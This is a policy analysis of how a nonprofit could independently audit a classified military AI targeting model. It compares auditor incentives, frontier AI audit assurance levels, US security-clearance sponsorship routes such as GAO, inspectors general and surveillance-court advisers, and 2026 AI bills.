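A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them, which resembles the old system in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of bundled debts. Its internal monitoring team judged the debts more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the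 gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both fit the Gujarat findings.

Some evidence points the other way. An auditor with a reputation for honesty can charge more, because its approval is worth more to the client. In separate work on Gujarat, the same economists found some signs of this even under the old system. The effect should be stronger where a few well-known firms dominate, although Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without a regulator. Frequent changes of auditor also create extra work in complicated businesses, because each new firm has to learn the client's books. There may also be easier remedies than changing who pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of financial audits in which results improved when lead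 auditors had to sign their findings.

### Independence and assurance in frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI, so they have an interest in the market they describe. Under the proposal, an auditor must be a third party with no direct financial stake in the company. An audit firm must also avoid depending on any one client for much of its income, keep audits separate from consulting, and charge a fee that does not depend on the findings.

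They don't think this is enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They therefore want progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few studies available.

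They also define four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could miss | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; tests through the developer's ordinary interface, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
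| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's workings, internal records and staff | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | Varied income, and a waiting period for staff who move between company and auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Payment from someone other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
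| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor can therefore reach level 1 or 2 while the company it audits pays for the audit.

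In the proposal, security clearances appear only at level 4, where an auditor may need them. The proposal is for commercial developers, which can show an outsider nearly anything they choose. The nonprofit would need clearances to test the command's targeting system, even for three weeks at level 1.

The rules companies have accepted so far are looser. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the complaint seems fair. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that goes further. Under its terms, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators,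 give them other significant business, or make payment depend on findings. A Gujarat auditor on a flat fee could have met all these conditions and still had to worry about losing next year's contract.

### A clearinghouse to assign and fund evaluators

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose something closer to the Gujarat reform in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee the auditing firms. Industry fees would fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each developer, so companies could no longer pick the firm they expected to be most lenient.

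They prefer private auditors under government oversight to direct testing by a federal agency, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. That worry also applies to the clearinghouse, which would be federal too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes a pooled fund that would belong to an independent nonprofit. It would set eligibility rules for assessors, such as requiring strong internal security and experience attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

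The clearinghouse's fee scheme would be opt-in, so a developer that expected bad results could presumably stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding the ordinary audits.

### How far the evidence applies to classified AI

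The command has more reason to want accurate results than a textile factory does, because its own soldiers may die if its targeting model overlooks an enemy rocket launcher. The factory's owner loses little if the river is dirtier than the audit claims. Before buying the system, the command is much like an investor who pays for a rating. Once it has spent the money and told its superiors that the system works, it is more like a company paying for a rating of its own bonds, because it now has a reason to want a favorable result.

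The command also has more reason to care when the model misses a launcher, which harms soldiers, than when it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, which mostly harms civilians. A tester chosen and paid by the command might therefore report missed launchers quite reliably but look less hard for misidentified buses.

A biased AI auditor would probably report its numbers honestly but choose easy tests or leave out awkward facts, unlike the auditors in Gujarat who reported false readings. A randomly chosen auditor might have done no better than the 1998 missile-defence reviewers if given the same narrow assignment. Someone other than the command would therefore need to choose both the auditor and the questions.

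Repeat checks are feasible for AI, and in one way easier than for a river, because a second team can run the same intelligence reports through a saved copy of the model. But that team would also need clearances, and the command would have to keep the copy. Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Few of them are likely to hold the right clearances. A sponsor with only two cleared teams to choose from would have little choice, and might do better to appoint one for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits.

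An accurate report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Gujarat, the regulator received the audits and could close a factory. If the nonprofit's report went only to the command, better incentives for the auditor might change the report's findings without changing how the command used the model.

The largest difference is the command's control over access. Suppose that testing the command's systems earns the nonprofit $1 million a year, and that an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing access next year from 5% to 30% (these figures are invented). The report would cost it an expected $250,000, even if an independent fund paid the fee. The fund could remove that loss by guaranteeing the money or offering other work, but it could not restore the testers' access.

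Factories in Gujarat did not have this power over an assigned auditor. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The command faces no comparable penalty if it decides that the nonprofit has no need-to-know. For commercial audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason. This approach works less well for a classified system, because the public may never learn that the command refused.

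## Who can already be cleared without the audited agency's sponsorship?

Power-company executives, small software firms, defence lawyers and a surveillance court's technical advisers can get US clearances without a contract from the agency whose secrets they want to see. Some other official body requests the clearance for them. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens when a cleared person wants to read a particular document and its owner objects.

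### Homeland Security's programme for infrastructure companies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants to share classified information about hacking threats with the companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Many of these companies do no classified work, so they have no contract on which to base a clearance. *Executive Order 13549* (Obama, 2010) set up a programme for clearing people in state and local government and in private industry. *Executive Order 13691* (Obama, 2015) let the secretary of homeland security decide which organisations and employees in a critical infrastructure programme are eligible for classified information.

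The entry conditions are nearly the reverse of the usual ones. Under section 2004.32(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation can join only if it has no contract that already requires classified access, no existing clearance and no need to store classified material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020), DHS also takes on much the same duties as a company's own security officer. That would spare the nonprofit some administration, although it would still need a cleared person as its contact.

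The programme could cover far more than infrastructure companies. The 2010 order defines the private sector to include subject matter experts who assist with critical infrastructure, and "other persons" who cannot get a clearance through the industrial programme but whom the secretary finds to need one. Congress used similarly open language in 6 U.S.C. 662, which makes the application process available to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". These provisions would probably let a secretary clear AI auditors for their expertise, without buying anything from them.

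That authority would be much harder to use for the targeting system. The regulation limits the programme to sharing cybersecurity information among critical infrastructure partners. That might cover a test of whether hackers could corrupt a power company's AI model, but not a count of how often a military model misreads intelligence reports. Clearances normally stop at Secret, and the sponsoring agency must justify anything higher case by case.

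Under section 1.3(g) of Obama's 2010 order, the agency that controls a classified computer system still decides who gets access to it, separately from eligibility. DHS could therefore clear all twelve of the nonprofit's staff without any of them getting an account on the targeting system. DHS could also end their eligibility once it decided they no longer needed access.

### BRIDGES, a sponsor for companies without classified work

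DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a pilot scheme called BRIDGES for companies that needed a classified contract to justify a facility clearance, but needed the clearance to do classified work. DARPA called this a "cyclical pattern" (DARPA, 2022). The scheme began in March 2023 and ran for 30 months.

A company submitted a proposal of about four pages on a topic chosen by the government. If officials liked it, they added the company to an existing research agreement with a consortium led by MITRE, the nonprofit that had also managed JASON's contract. DARPA then sent DCSA a sponsorship request and a DD 254 covering the consortium. According to DARPA's *BRIDGES*, a page of answers for applicants, members received $50,000 a year and had to cover half the costs. They could use MITRE's secure rooms in Massachusetts and Virginia, and those with the right clearances could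 attend meetings up to and above Top Secret, including those on compartmented material. Members were mainly required to develop ideas, write classified papers about them and compete for further work.

Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "classified contract" to include agreements and grants that require classified access. An agency could therefore sponsor the nonprofit based on a government research grant to study targeting errors. DARPA used a flexible research agreement known as an "other transaction" and still gave DCSA the form its reviewers expect.

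DARPA selected and sponsored 19 companies, according to Chang's *DARPA's BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation*. Their clearances were to remain in effect through September 2026, and a Space Force office was preparing to copy the model. Chang, who works in the Space Force's public affairs office, does not say how many of the companies went on to win classified contracts. That number matters because a member needed a contract outside the program to keep its clearance. The DARPA program manager could also end a company's membership at any time.

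BRIDGES shows that one part of the Pentagon can sponsor an organisation with no existing classified customer. The nonprofit might have qualified as a "nontraditional" contractor, but not as a small business, because federal rules limit that category to for-profit firms. However, each topic's government sponsors decided whom to admit, and other officials still controlled access to their own systems. The companies joined to find customers, so they had little reason to press a reluctant command for evidence that its software was failing.

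### Defence lawyers and the court's security officer

When the Justice Department prosecutes a case that involves classified evidence, a defense lawyer may need a clearance despite working for neither the government nor a cleared contractor. In 2023, for example, the judge in Donald Trump's Florida documents case ordered his lawyers to contact the Justice Department and start the clearance process, ClearanceJobs reported.

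The process depends on a security officer who works for the court. Under Chief Justice John Roberts's 2010 rules, reproduced in the U.S. Code, the trial judge designates the officer from a specialist group at the Justice Department. The officer serves "in a neutral capacity" and answers to the court for the security of its classified material. According to *Keeping Government Secrets*, the Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, there are nine of these officers. They work separately from the prosecutors and often help the government's opponents. Their colleagues help defence lawyers through the clearance process.

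This arrangement suggests that an independent sponsor does not need its own vetting service. Justice Department staff can handle the forms and check the safes while taking instructions from a judge. But the executive branch still does the vetting, and prosecutors can resist disclosure even to lawyers who pass it.

Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge decides at two stages what classified information the defence lawyers need. Before trial, prosecutors can privately ask the judge for permission to remove secrets from documents they must give the defence, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of facts. If the defendant later wants to use classified information at trial, the judge holds a hearing on whether it is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors may again offer a substitute, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant "substantially the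 same ability to make his defense".

If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still block disclosure with a sworn statement. The judge must then dismiss the charges unless that would not serve the interests of justice. In that case, the judge can instead dismiss particular counts, decide a disputed issue against the government or exclude a witness's testimony. Prosecutors can appeal before any of these orders takes effect, and if they lose, they can still withdraw their objection to disclosure.

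An AI audit has no charges to dismiss, so a similar law would need another penalty for refusal, perhaps a halt to new spending on the system. The test for substitutes would be easier to adapt. The command could remove an informant's details from a report if the nonprofit could still measure the model's errors nearly as well.

#### When a clearance is not enough

Adel Daoud was 18 when undercover FBI employees began corresponding with him about terrorism. In September 2012 he tried to detonate a fake bomb outside a Chicago bar, believing that the device, which an agent had supplied, was real. His lawyers, who held Top Secret clearances, wanted to read the government's applications for surveillance warrants and check them for false statements.

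The trial judge ordered the government to hand over the applications, which no court had done before. A federal appeals court reversed the order in *United States of America v. Adel Daoud* (Posner, 2014). Surveillance law allowed disclosure only if it was "necessary" to decide whether the surveillance had been legal, and the trial judge had said she could decide without it. Posner also rejected the argument that cleared lawyers posed no security risk, writing that they might inadvertently reveal clues while defending their client. Over 1.5 million Americans held Top Secret clearances, and he thought leaks were already too common for a clearance to guarantee access.

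Posner accepted that it was hard to challenge a warrant application without reading it, but said the judge could read it instead, alongside the defence's account of events. The appeals judges did this themselves. They also sent Daoud's lawyers out of the room and questioned the government's lawyer in a closed hearing. As in the *Al-Haramain* case, cleared lawyers never got to use the documents they had asked for.

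A judge can reasonably check a warrant application by reading it privately and comparing its claims with the evidence. Private reading would be a poor substitute for the nonprofit's test, which requires running the model.

### Advisers to the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers government requests for secret surveillance, usually without hearing from the other side. In 2015 Congress created a pool of outside advisers to the court, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"). The presiding judges of the court and its appeals court choose the advisers. They must be eligible for classified access and may offer "legal or technical expertise", according to the statute quoted in the surveillance court's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020).

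The court's list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, contains ten people. One is Laura Donohue, a Georgetown law professor, and four are technical specialists from companies or a security training institute. The two most recent additions, both lawyers, joined in February 2026. University researchers and private engineers can therefore advise on some of the government's most secret activities without being chosen by the agencies that carry them out.

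The executive branch still checks the clearances of court-appointed advisers, while the judges decide which materials are relevant to their work. For instance, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) appointed Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer, after the Justice Department's security staff had confirmed his eligibility. The court then decided for itself which materials were relevant.

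In a later case, the surveillance court appointed another lawyer, Amy Jeffress, on 14 December 2020 and identified material that it considered relevant to her duties and consistent with national security to share with her. The order set a date of 18 December, or whenever officials confirmed that she had the necessary clearances and access approvals, according to the U.S. government's *Notice Concerning the Court's Order of December 14, 2020, Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020). Slow approvals could still have delayed her, but the agency concerned did not decide alone whether she needed the documents.

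Of the existing arrangements, this comes closest to letting the command describe the danger of disclosure while somebody else decides whether the audit is worth that risk. It works because the government needs the court's approval and must show the judges its secrets to get it. The command doesn't need a judge's permission to use a targeting model, so no court has reason to appoint the nonprofit. An adviser also serves only until the case ends, comments on it using whatever papers the judge considers relevant, and has no general power to test the government's software.

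Congress can change the advisers' position too. In April 2026, Roy proposed in *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026) that the Senate put forward candidates for the judges to designate. On 12 June, the part of surveillance law that includes Section 702 lapsed (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Section 702 had allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The provision for advisers is in another part of the law and did not lapse, but the advisers could have fewer large programmes to examine once the remaining Section 702 orders expire.

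### GAO's right to records

GAO arranges its auditors' clearances itself and certifies them to the agencies it visits, rather than waiting for an agency to sponsor them. Under 31 U.S.C. 716, agencies must give the comptroller general, who heads GAO, the information that GAO requires about their duties and activities.

If an agency delays, the comptroller general can send its head a written demand with a 20-day deadline. After that, GAO can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue. GAO rarely sues. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit over Vice President Cheney's energy task force because the comptroller general lacked standing. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue.

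GAO can sue for records, but not for those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or those that another statute specifically protects. The president or the White House budget director can also block a lawsuit by certifying that a record falls under certain freedom-of-information exemptions and that its release would substantially impair the government's operations. A 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence calls for cooperation with GAO, but generally excludes collection operations and intelligence analysis.

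For the targeting system, GAO would have a strong claim to the contract, the test results and the command's records of errors. Its claim to the underlying intelligence reports would be weaker, but testers need those reports to check whether the model read them correctly. The command could also argue that a right to "information" and "records" does not include a right to run the model on its network, and the statute does not plainly settle that point.

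#### Could GAO bring the nonprofit with it?

GAO could probably bring in a nonprofit's staff. Section 731 of the same title lets the comptroller general hire experts and consultants, and GAO used outside consultants in its missile-defence review. It would be simplest to hire some of the nonprofit's staff individually. They would work under GAO's direction and use its clearance process, which might avoid the need to clear the whole organisation.

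GAO could also try to hire the nonprofit under a contract. The Pentagon's 2006 industrial security manual listed GAO among the bodies whose contractors the Pentagon would clear, so GAO has at least been able to act as a sponsor. Its sponsorship would be independent, because the command neither funds nor directs GAO. The nonprofit would not automatically get all of GAO's legal rights, because the access statute is written for the comptroller general. An agency could also object to a particular consultant or decline to add that person to a compartment's access list.

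The nonprofit would also lose control of the project, because GAO would choose the questions, own the report and have to protect the command's secrets. GAO mostly works on what Congress asks for or requires by law, and Congress could assign it a specific audit. The *FISA 702 Bill* (2026), for example, would require GAO to audit the procedures for choosing surveillance targets. A similar clause could require a test of targeting software and settle the argument about access to a running model by expressly including that access.

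### Inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, misconduct and poor performance from inside an agency. By law they have timely access to all records available to that agency, and since 2016 only a statute that expressly limits an inspector general's access can override that right. Inspectors general can also hire experts and contract with private organisations for audits and studies.

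The Pentagon's inspector general may therefore be the nonprofit's most practical sponsor. The office could hire the testers, ask DCSA to clear them and treat the targeting system as one of the department's own programmes. The command could not lawfully refuse the inspector general's request for records just because it saw no need for an audit.

The secretary of defense could stop the work, though. A special rule for the Pentagon, 5 U.S.C. 408, puts its inspector general under the secretary's authority for inquiries that need information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can prohibit the office from starting or finishing such an inquiry when necessary to protect national security. A test of targeting software would almost certainly fall within the rule.

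Even so, this is better than a refusal by the command, because someone more senior makes the decision and a record of it goes to people who control the budget. The inspector general must tell committees of Congress within 30 days that the secretary has used the power, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons.

The inspector general's own job is less secure. The president can remove inspectors general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without that notice. In September 2025, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

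### Cleared congressional staff

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a clearance, by virtue of their office. Their staff need one, which the House or Senate requests and the executive branch processes. An auditor could join a congressional committee's staff or, with the necessary approval, consult for the committee. The audited agency would not have to sponsor the appointment.

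Congress's access to documents is less certain because it depends mostly on negotiation, backed by subpoenas, budgets and the threat of new laws. For the most closely held special access programs, the secretary of defense can limit reporting to the leading members of a few committees, so their technical staff may see nothing.

Congress sometimes grants a specific right of access by law. Under a 2024 law, certain congressional leaders and committee heads can attend the surveillance court's proceedings or send designated staff. About two dozen people qualify, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. They previously had some access to the court's documents, but often received them late and sometimes only after demanding them.

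A Senate inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation programme shows why physical control still matters. In 2009, Senate staff began reading CIA records on computers in a building the agency provided. They eventually received more than six million pages and wrote a highly critical report. But CIA personnel removed hundreds of documents that staff could already see, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the Senate side of the network. The committee had cleared staff, a clear oversight role and considerable political power, but it was still using the audited agency's computers. The nonprofit would be doing the same if it tested the model on the command's premises.

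### Britain and Canada

In Britain, as in the United States, individuals cannot apply for government vetting themselves, so a department or an approved employer has to sponsor them. One outside reviewer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, can legally require intelligence agencies to supply documents and anything else the office needs. The commissioner is a senior judge who oversees surveillance, with advice from a technology panel that has included university scientists. Their work concerns surveillance powers, however, and would not normally include military targeting.

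Canada has gone further with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which can examine national security and intelligence work in any federal department. Section 9 of its 2019 statute entitles NSIRA to any information a department holds, including legally privileged advice but not cabinet confidences. Departments must supply the documents and explanations that NSIRA considers necessary, so in effect NSIRA makes the need-to-know decision.

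Despite its right to information, NSIRA has complained in its annual reports of slow or incomplete access, especially at Canada's signals intelligence agency. Its recommendations are not binding, and its members and staff still need clearances. A Canadian university would benefit only if it worked for NSIRA, because outsiders do not share the right. But a department that wanted to withhold an AI system's test records from NSIRA would have to explain why the law did not apply, and could not refuse just by deciding that the reviewers had no need for them.

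### How the routes compare

In the table, "owner" means the agency that controls the classified information or system. The last column leaves out the power to revoke an individual's clearance, which the executive branch keeps on every US route.

| Route | Who sponsors or requests the clearance | Who decides need-to-know | What the person may see | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security programme | DHS or another sponsoring agency | The owner | Mainly cybersecurity threats, usually up to Secret | DHS, the sponsoring agency or the owner |
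| BRIDGES | DARPA | The owner | Research problems that officials chose to share, up to compartmented material | DARPA's program manager or the owner |
| Defence lawyers | The court, through its security officer | The judge, although the attorney general can refuse and risk losing the case | Evidence the defence needs, or an adequate substitute | The judge; access ends with the case |
| Surveillance court advisers | The court, with Justice Department checks | The court, within national security limits | Material relevant to one case | The court |
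| GAO staff and consultants | GAO | GAO, under statute, with exceptions for intelligence | Agency records and information | GAO; the president can block some lawsuits |
| Pentagon inspector general's staff and contractors | The inspector general | The inspector general, unless the secretary intervenes | Records available to the Pentagon | The inspector general or the secretary |
| Congressional staff | The House or Senate | Usually the owner, under political pressure | What the owner agrees to share or a law requires | The employing committee or the owner |
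| Canada's NSIRA | The Canadian government, for NSIRA | NSIRA, under statute | Nearly all relevant information except cabinet confidences | NSIRA for its own staff; Parliament can change the right |

Independent sponsorship is therefore legally possible in the United States, and DARPA arranged something close to it with a four-page proposal and a research agreement. But DHS and DARPA could only help outsiders become eligible for access. The agency that owns the information decides who needs to know it, and its control weakens only where a judge can order disclosure or a statute gives the reviewer a right to information. This suggests that the nonprofit should work for the Pentagon's inspector general or GAO, though either office would decide what the nonprofit tested and who read the results.

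## Which proposals would give AI auditors an independent sponsor, and would they work?

GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can already sponsor outside testers, but neither has an undisputed right to run the command's targeting model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, the White House and members of Congress proposed several ways to bring outside experts into the government's AI work. Most of the proposals cover commercial models or emergencies, and none seems designed to get an auditor into a military system against its owner's wishes. Congress could write a law to provide that access, with GAO as the sponsor, but the president would probably keep the power to refuse.

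### FFRDCs as assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the classified benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created. Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Pentagon to designate some FFRDCs as third-party assessors and names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The four already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so Liu expects the extra time and cost to be manageable. They also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final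 decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorise them.

A second group of experts would probably catch some errors. But the plan mainly protects the assessors from the companies, and an auditor of classified AI also needs protection from the government. All four candidates depend on the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so the centre would be checking its own sponsor's decisions. Lincoln Laboratory's scientists took part in the narrowly defined missile-defence review of 1998.

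Liu also proposes that NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. This half of the plan may be more useful to universities, because an outside group could at least find out whether it qualified.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the AI benchmark with drug approvals and car safety checks, for which the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The benchmark has no such records, and Liu's assessors would not create any for the public, because they would also work in secret.

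### A reserve of cleared experts

In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central hiring agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The deadline passed on 3 October 2026. Initial planning would have been enough to meet it, because the memorandum sets no date by which the reserve must exist, and it is unclear how much further the work has gone. The memorandum also leaves open who would grant the members security clearances and what they could examine. They would support federal work "as needed", which presumably means when an agency asks for them.

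The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) had worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). The paper covers planning for emergencies, including an accidental escalation set off by a military model that misclassifies something. It found that even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year.

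They therefore recommend a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear the experts in advance, train them together, and appoint them as temporary government employees when a crisis began. Reservists would get pay and job protections like those of military reservists. The researchers suggest placing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

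All four are outside the Pentagon, so the command would not be the sponsor. But an agency in a crisis wants help, and a reluctant command would have no reason to call anyone up. The reserve would help an auditor mainly by saving time. If the nonprofit's staff already held clearances through the reserve, another sponsor could use them without the usual wait.

LawAI's survey of hiring rules suggests how the borrowing might work. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can take staff on loan from universities and some nonprofits and share their salary costs. For-profit companies can't take part. This is a serious drawback in an emergency, when the government might want engineers from OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't affect the nonprofit. An agency can also appoint individuals as experts or consultants, but they can't do work that its regular employees already do.

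### Ashley Deeks's checks on secret AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security that military AI creates a "double black box". The public can't see how officials make secret decisions, and the officials can't fully see how their AI systems reach recommendations. Deeks doubts that any one remedy would be enough and proposes several.

Congress could pass a law regulating high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports. It could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff and a subcommittee for national security. Several executive branch agencies could review high-risk tools together, as they did with targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden.

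Deeks also expects some restraint from allies, state governments and technology companies, which have some leverage over how the government uses AI because it needs their information or infrastructure. The nonprofit has no comparable leverage, because the command can run its targeting system without it. Deeks does not propose security clearances for outside auditors, but the committee's staff could commission a test from them. The covert-action law is also a useful model for dealing with a president who wants to refuse access.

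### The bills in Congress

The main AI bills of 2026 would regulate the companies that build the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both the MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

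Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no clause in any of the three bills on clearances or on outside evaluators' access to classified systems. Neither does the sponsors' statement on the SAFE AI Act, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Both documents are summaries, and a bill's full text could contain such a clause. Still, a duty on companies to admit evaluators would not help the nonprofit once a company had installed its model on the command's classified network, because the command decides who gets an account there.

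An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, also focuses on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June. It covers topics from AI literacy to cybersecurity, but its rules for frontier models are the most important part for companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One supporter, quoted in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, was also seeking more money for CAISSI in the 2027 budget.

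Advocates outside Congress have asked for much the same kind of testing. A September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), called for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. Its signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The letter does not raise the problem of security clearances.

The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills could eventually become a good pool of auditors for military systems, because they would know the commercial models on which many of those systems depend. Congress could add a provision letting a government sponsor clear some of their staff, so that people who had tested a model for its developer could test it again inside a targeting system. They would still need a sponsor, and existing rules offer at least four candidates besides the Pentagon's inspector general.

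### Commerce, through CAISSI

The Commerce Department awards its own contracts, so it can be a sponsor under the industrial security rules. The Pentagon's 2006 manual listed Commerce and GAO among the bodies whose contractors the Pentagon would clear. CAISI, the department's AI centre, already has the job of testing AI, which gives the department a plausible government requirement to put on the form. The centre is also experienced, and the command neither funds nor directs it.

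Commerce could clear the nonprofit, but the department would have no law to cite when asking the command for an account on the targeting system. Congress told NIST to write security standards for civilian government computers but excluded national security systems, and NSPM-11 leaves the testing of those systems to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

CAISSI is also a weak institution, though its defenders can reply that Congress could fix this. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department far more power, and a law could also guarantee the centre's budget and give its director a fixed term. These changes would help with resources and might reduce political interference, but they would not settle a dispute between Commerce and the Pentagon, because both secretaries answer to the president. A stronger Commerce might also have a conflict of interest. If it had approved a commercial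 model for release, it could be reluctant to sponsor a test that might show the model failing in military use.

### An office under the intelligence director

Of the possible sponsors, only the director of national intelligence could reduce the number of agencies able to refuse compartmented access. By law the director has access to all national intelligence that federal agencies collect, unless the president orders otherwise, and the director's office sets the rules for compartmented intelligence. As a cognizant security agency, the office could also clear the nonprofit itself and press agencies to show the nonprofit the reports that the targeting model uses.

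The office's expertise would suit the part of the test about misread reports, but the office has less authority over how a military command uses those reports. The director probably could not order the command to let auditors watch its operators at work, so the nonprofit might learn how often the model was wrong but not how often people caught the mistakes.

The objection to this sponsor is that the director already has too many roles in AI policy. Jay Clayton, who holds the post, also chairs the White House's AI task force. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed deadlines with the task force and promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor,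 which was the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

In November Clayton also took over the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The head of that office reviews the test methods that NSPM-11 requires. If that review was still going on in November, Clayton may have been reviewing methods that came partly from his own intelligence staff.

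One option is to make the sponsor the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who has a separate legal right to the agencies' records. The director can stop one of the inspector general's reviews to protect vital national security interests, but must send Congress's intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. This arrangement would work well for auditing an intelligence agency's AI system. It would work less well for the targeting system, because that system belongs to a military command and most of what the inspector general can demand is intelligence.

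### GAO or another arm of Congress

GAO is the only one of the four that doesn't answer to the president. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. GAO already has the right to agency records and the power to hire consultants, so it could start without a new law. It has also published a framework for auditing the government's use of AI.

Judging by the missile-defence case, GAO's own staff might not be able to test the model well. The nonprofit could supply the missing skill, since its staff would design the test, run it and explain the results to GAO's auditors.

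Officials could reasonably object that GAO works for Congress, whose members might leak the results or use them in a budget fight. They may also fear that other countries will share less intelligence if they expect it to reach the legislature. GAO can reduce these risks by keeping the data on secure premises and classifying its findings appropriately, as it does for other secret programmes. Members of the relevant committees could then learn the model's error rate without seeing any intelligence reports. Some risk would remain, but these committees already receive secrets that would be at least as damaging if leaked.

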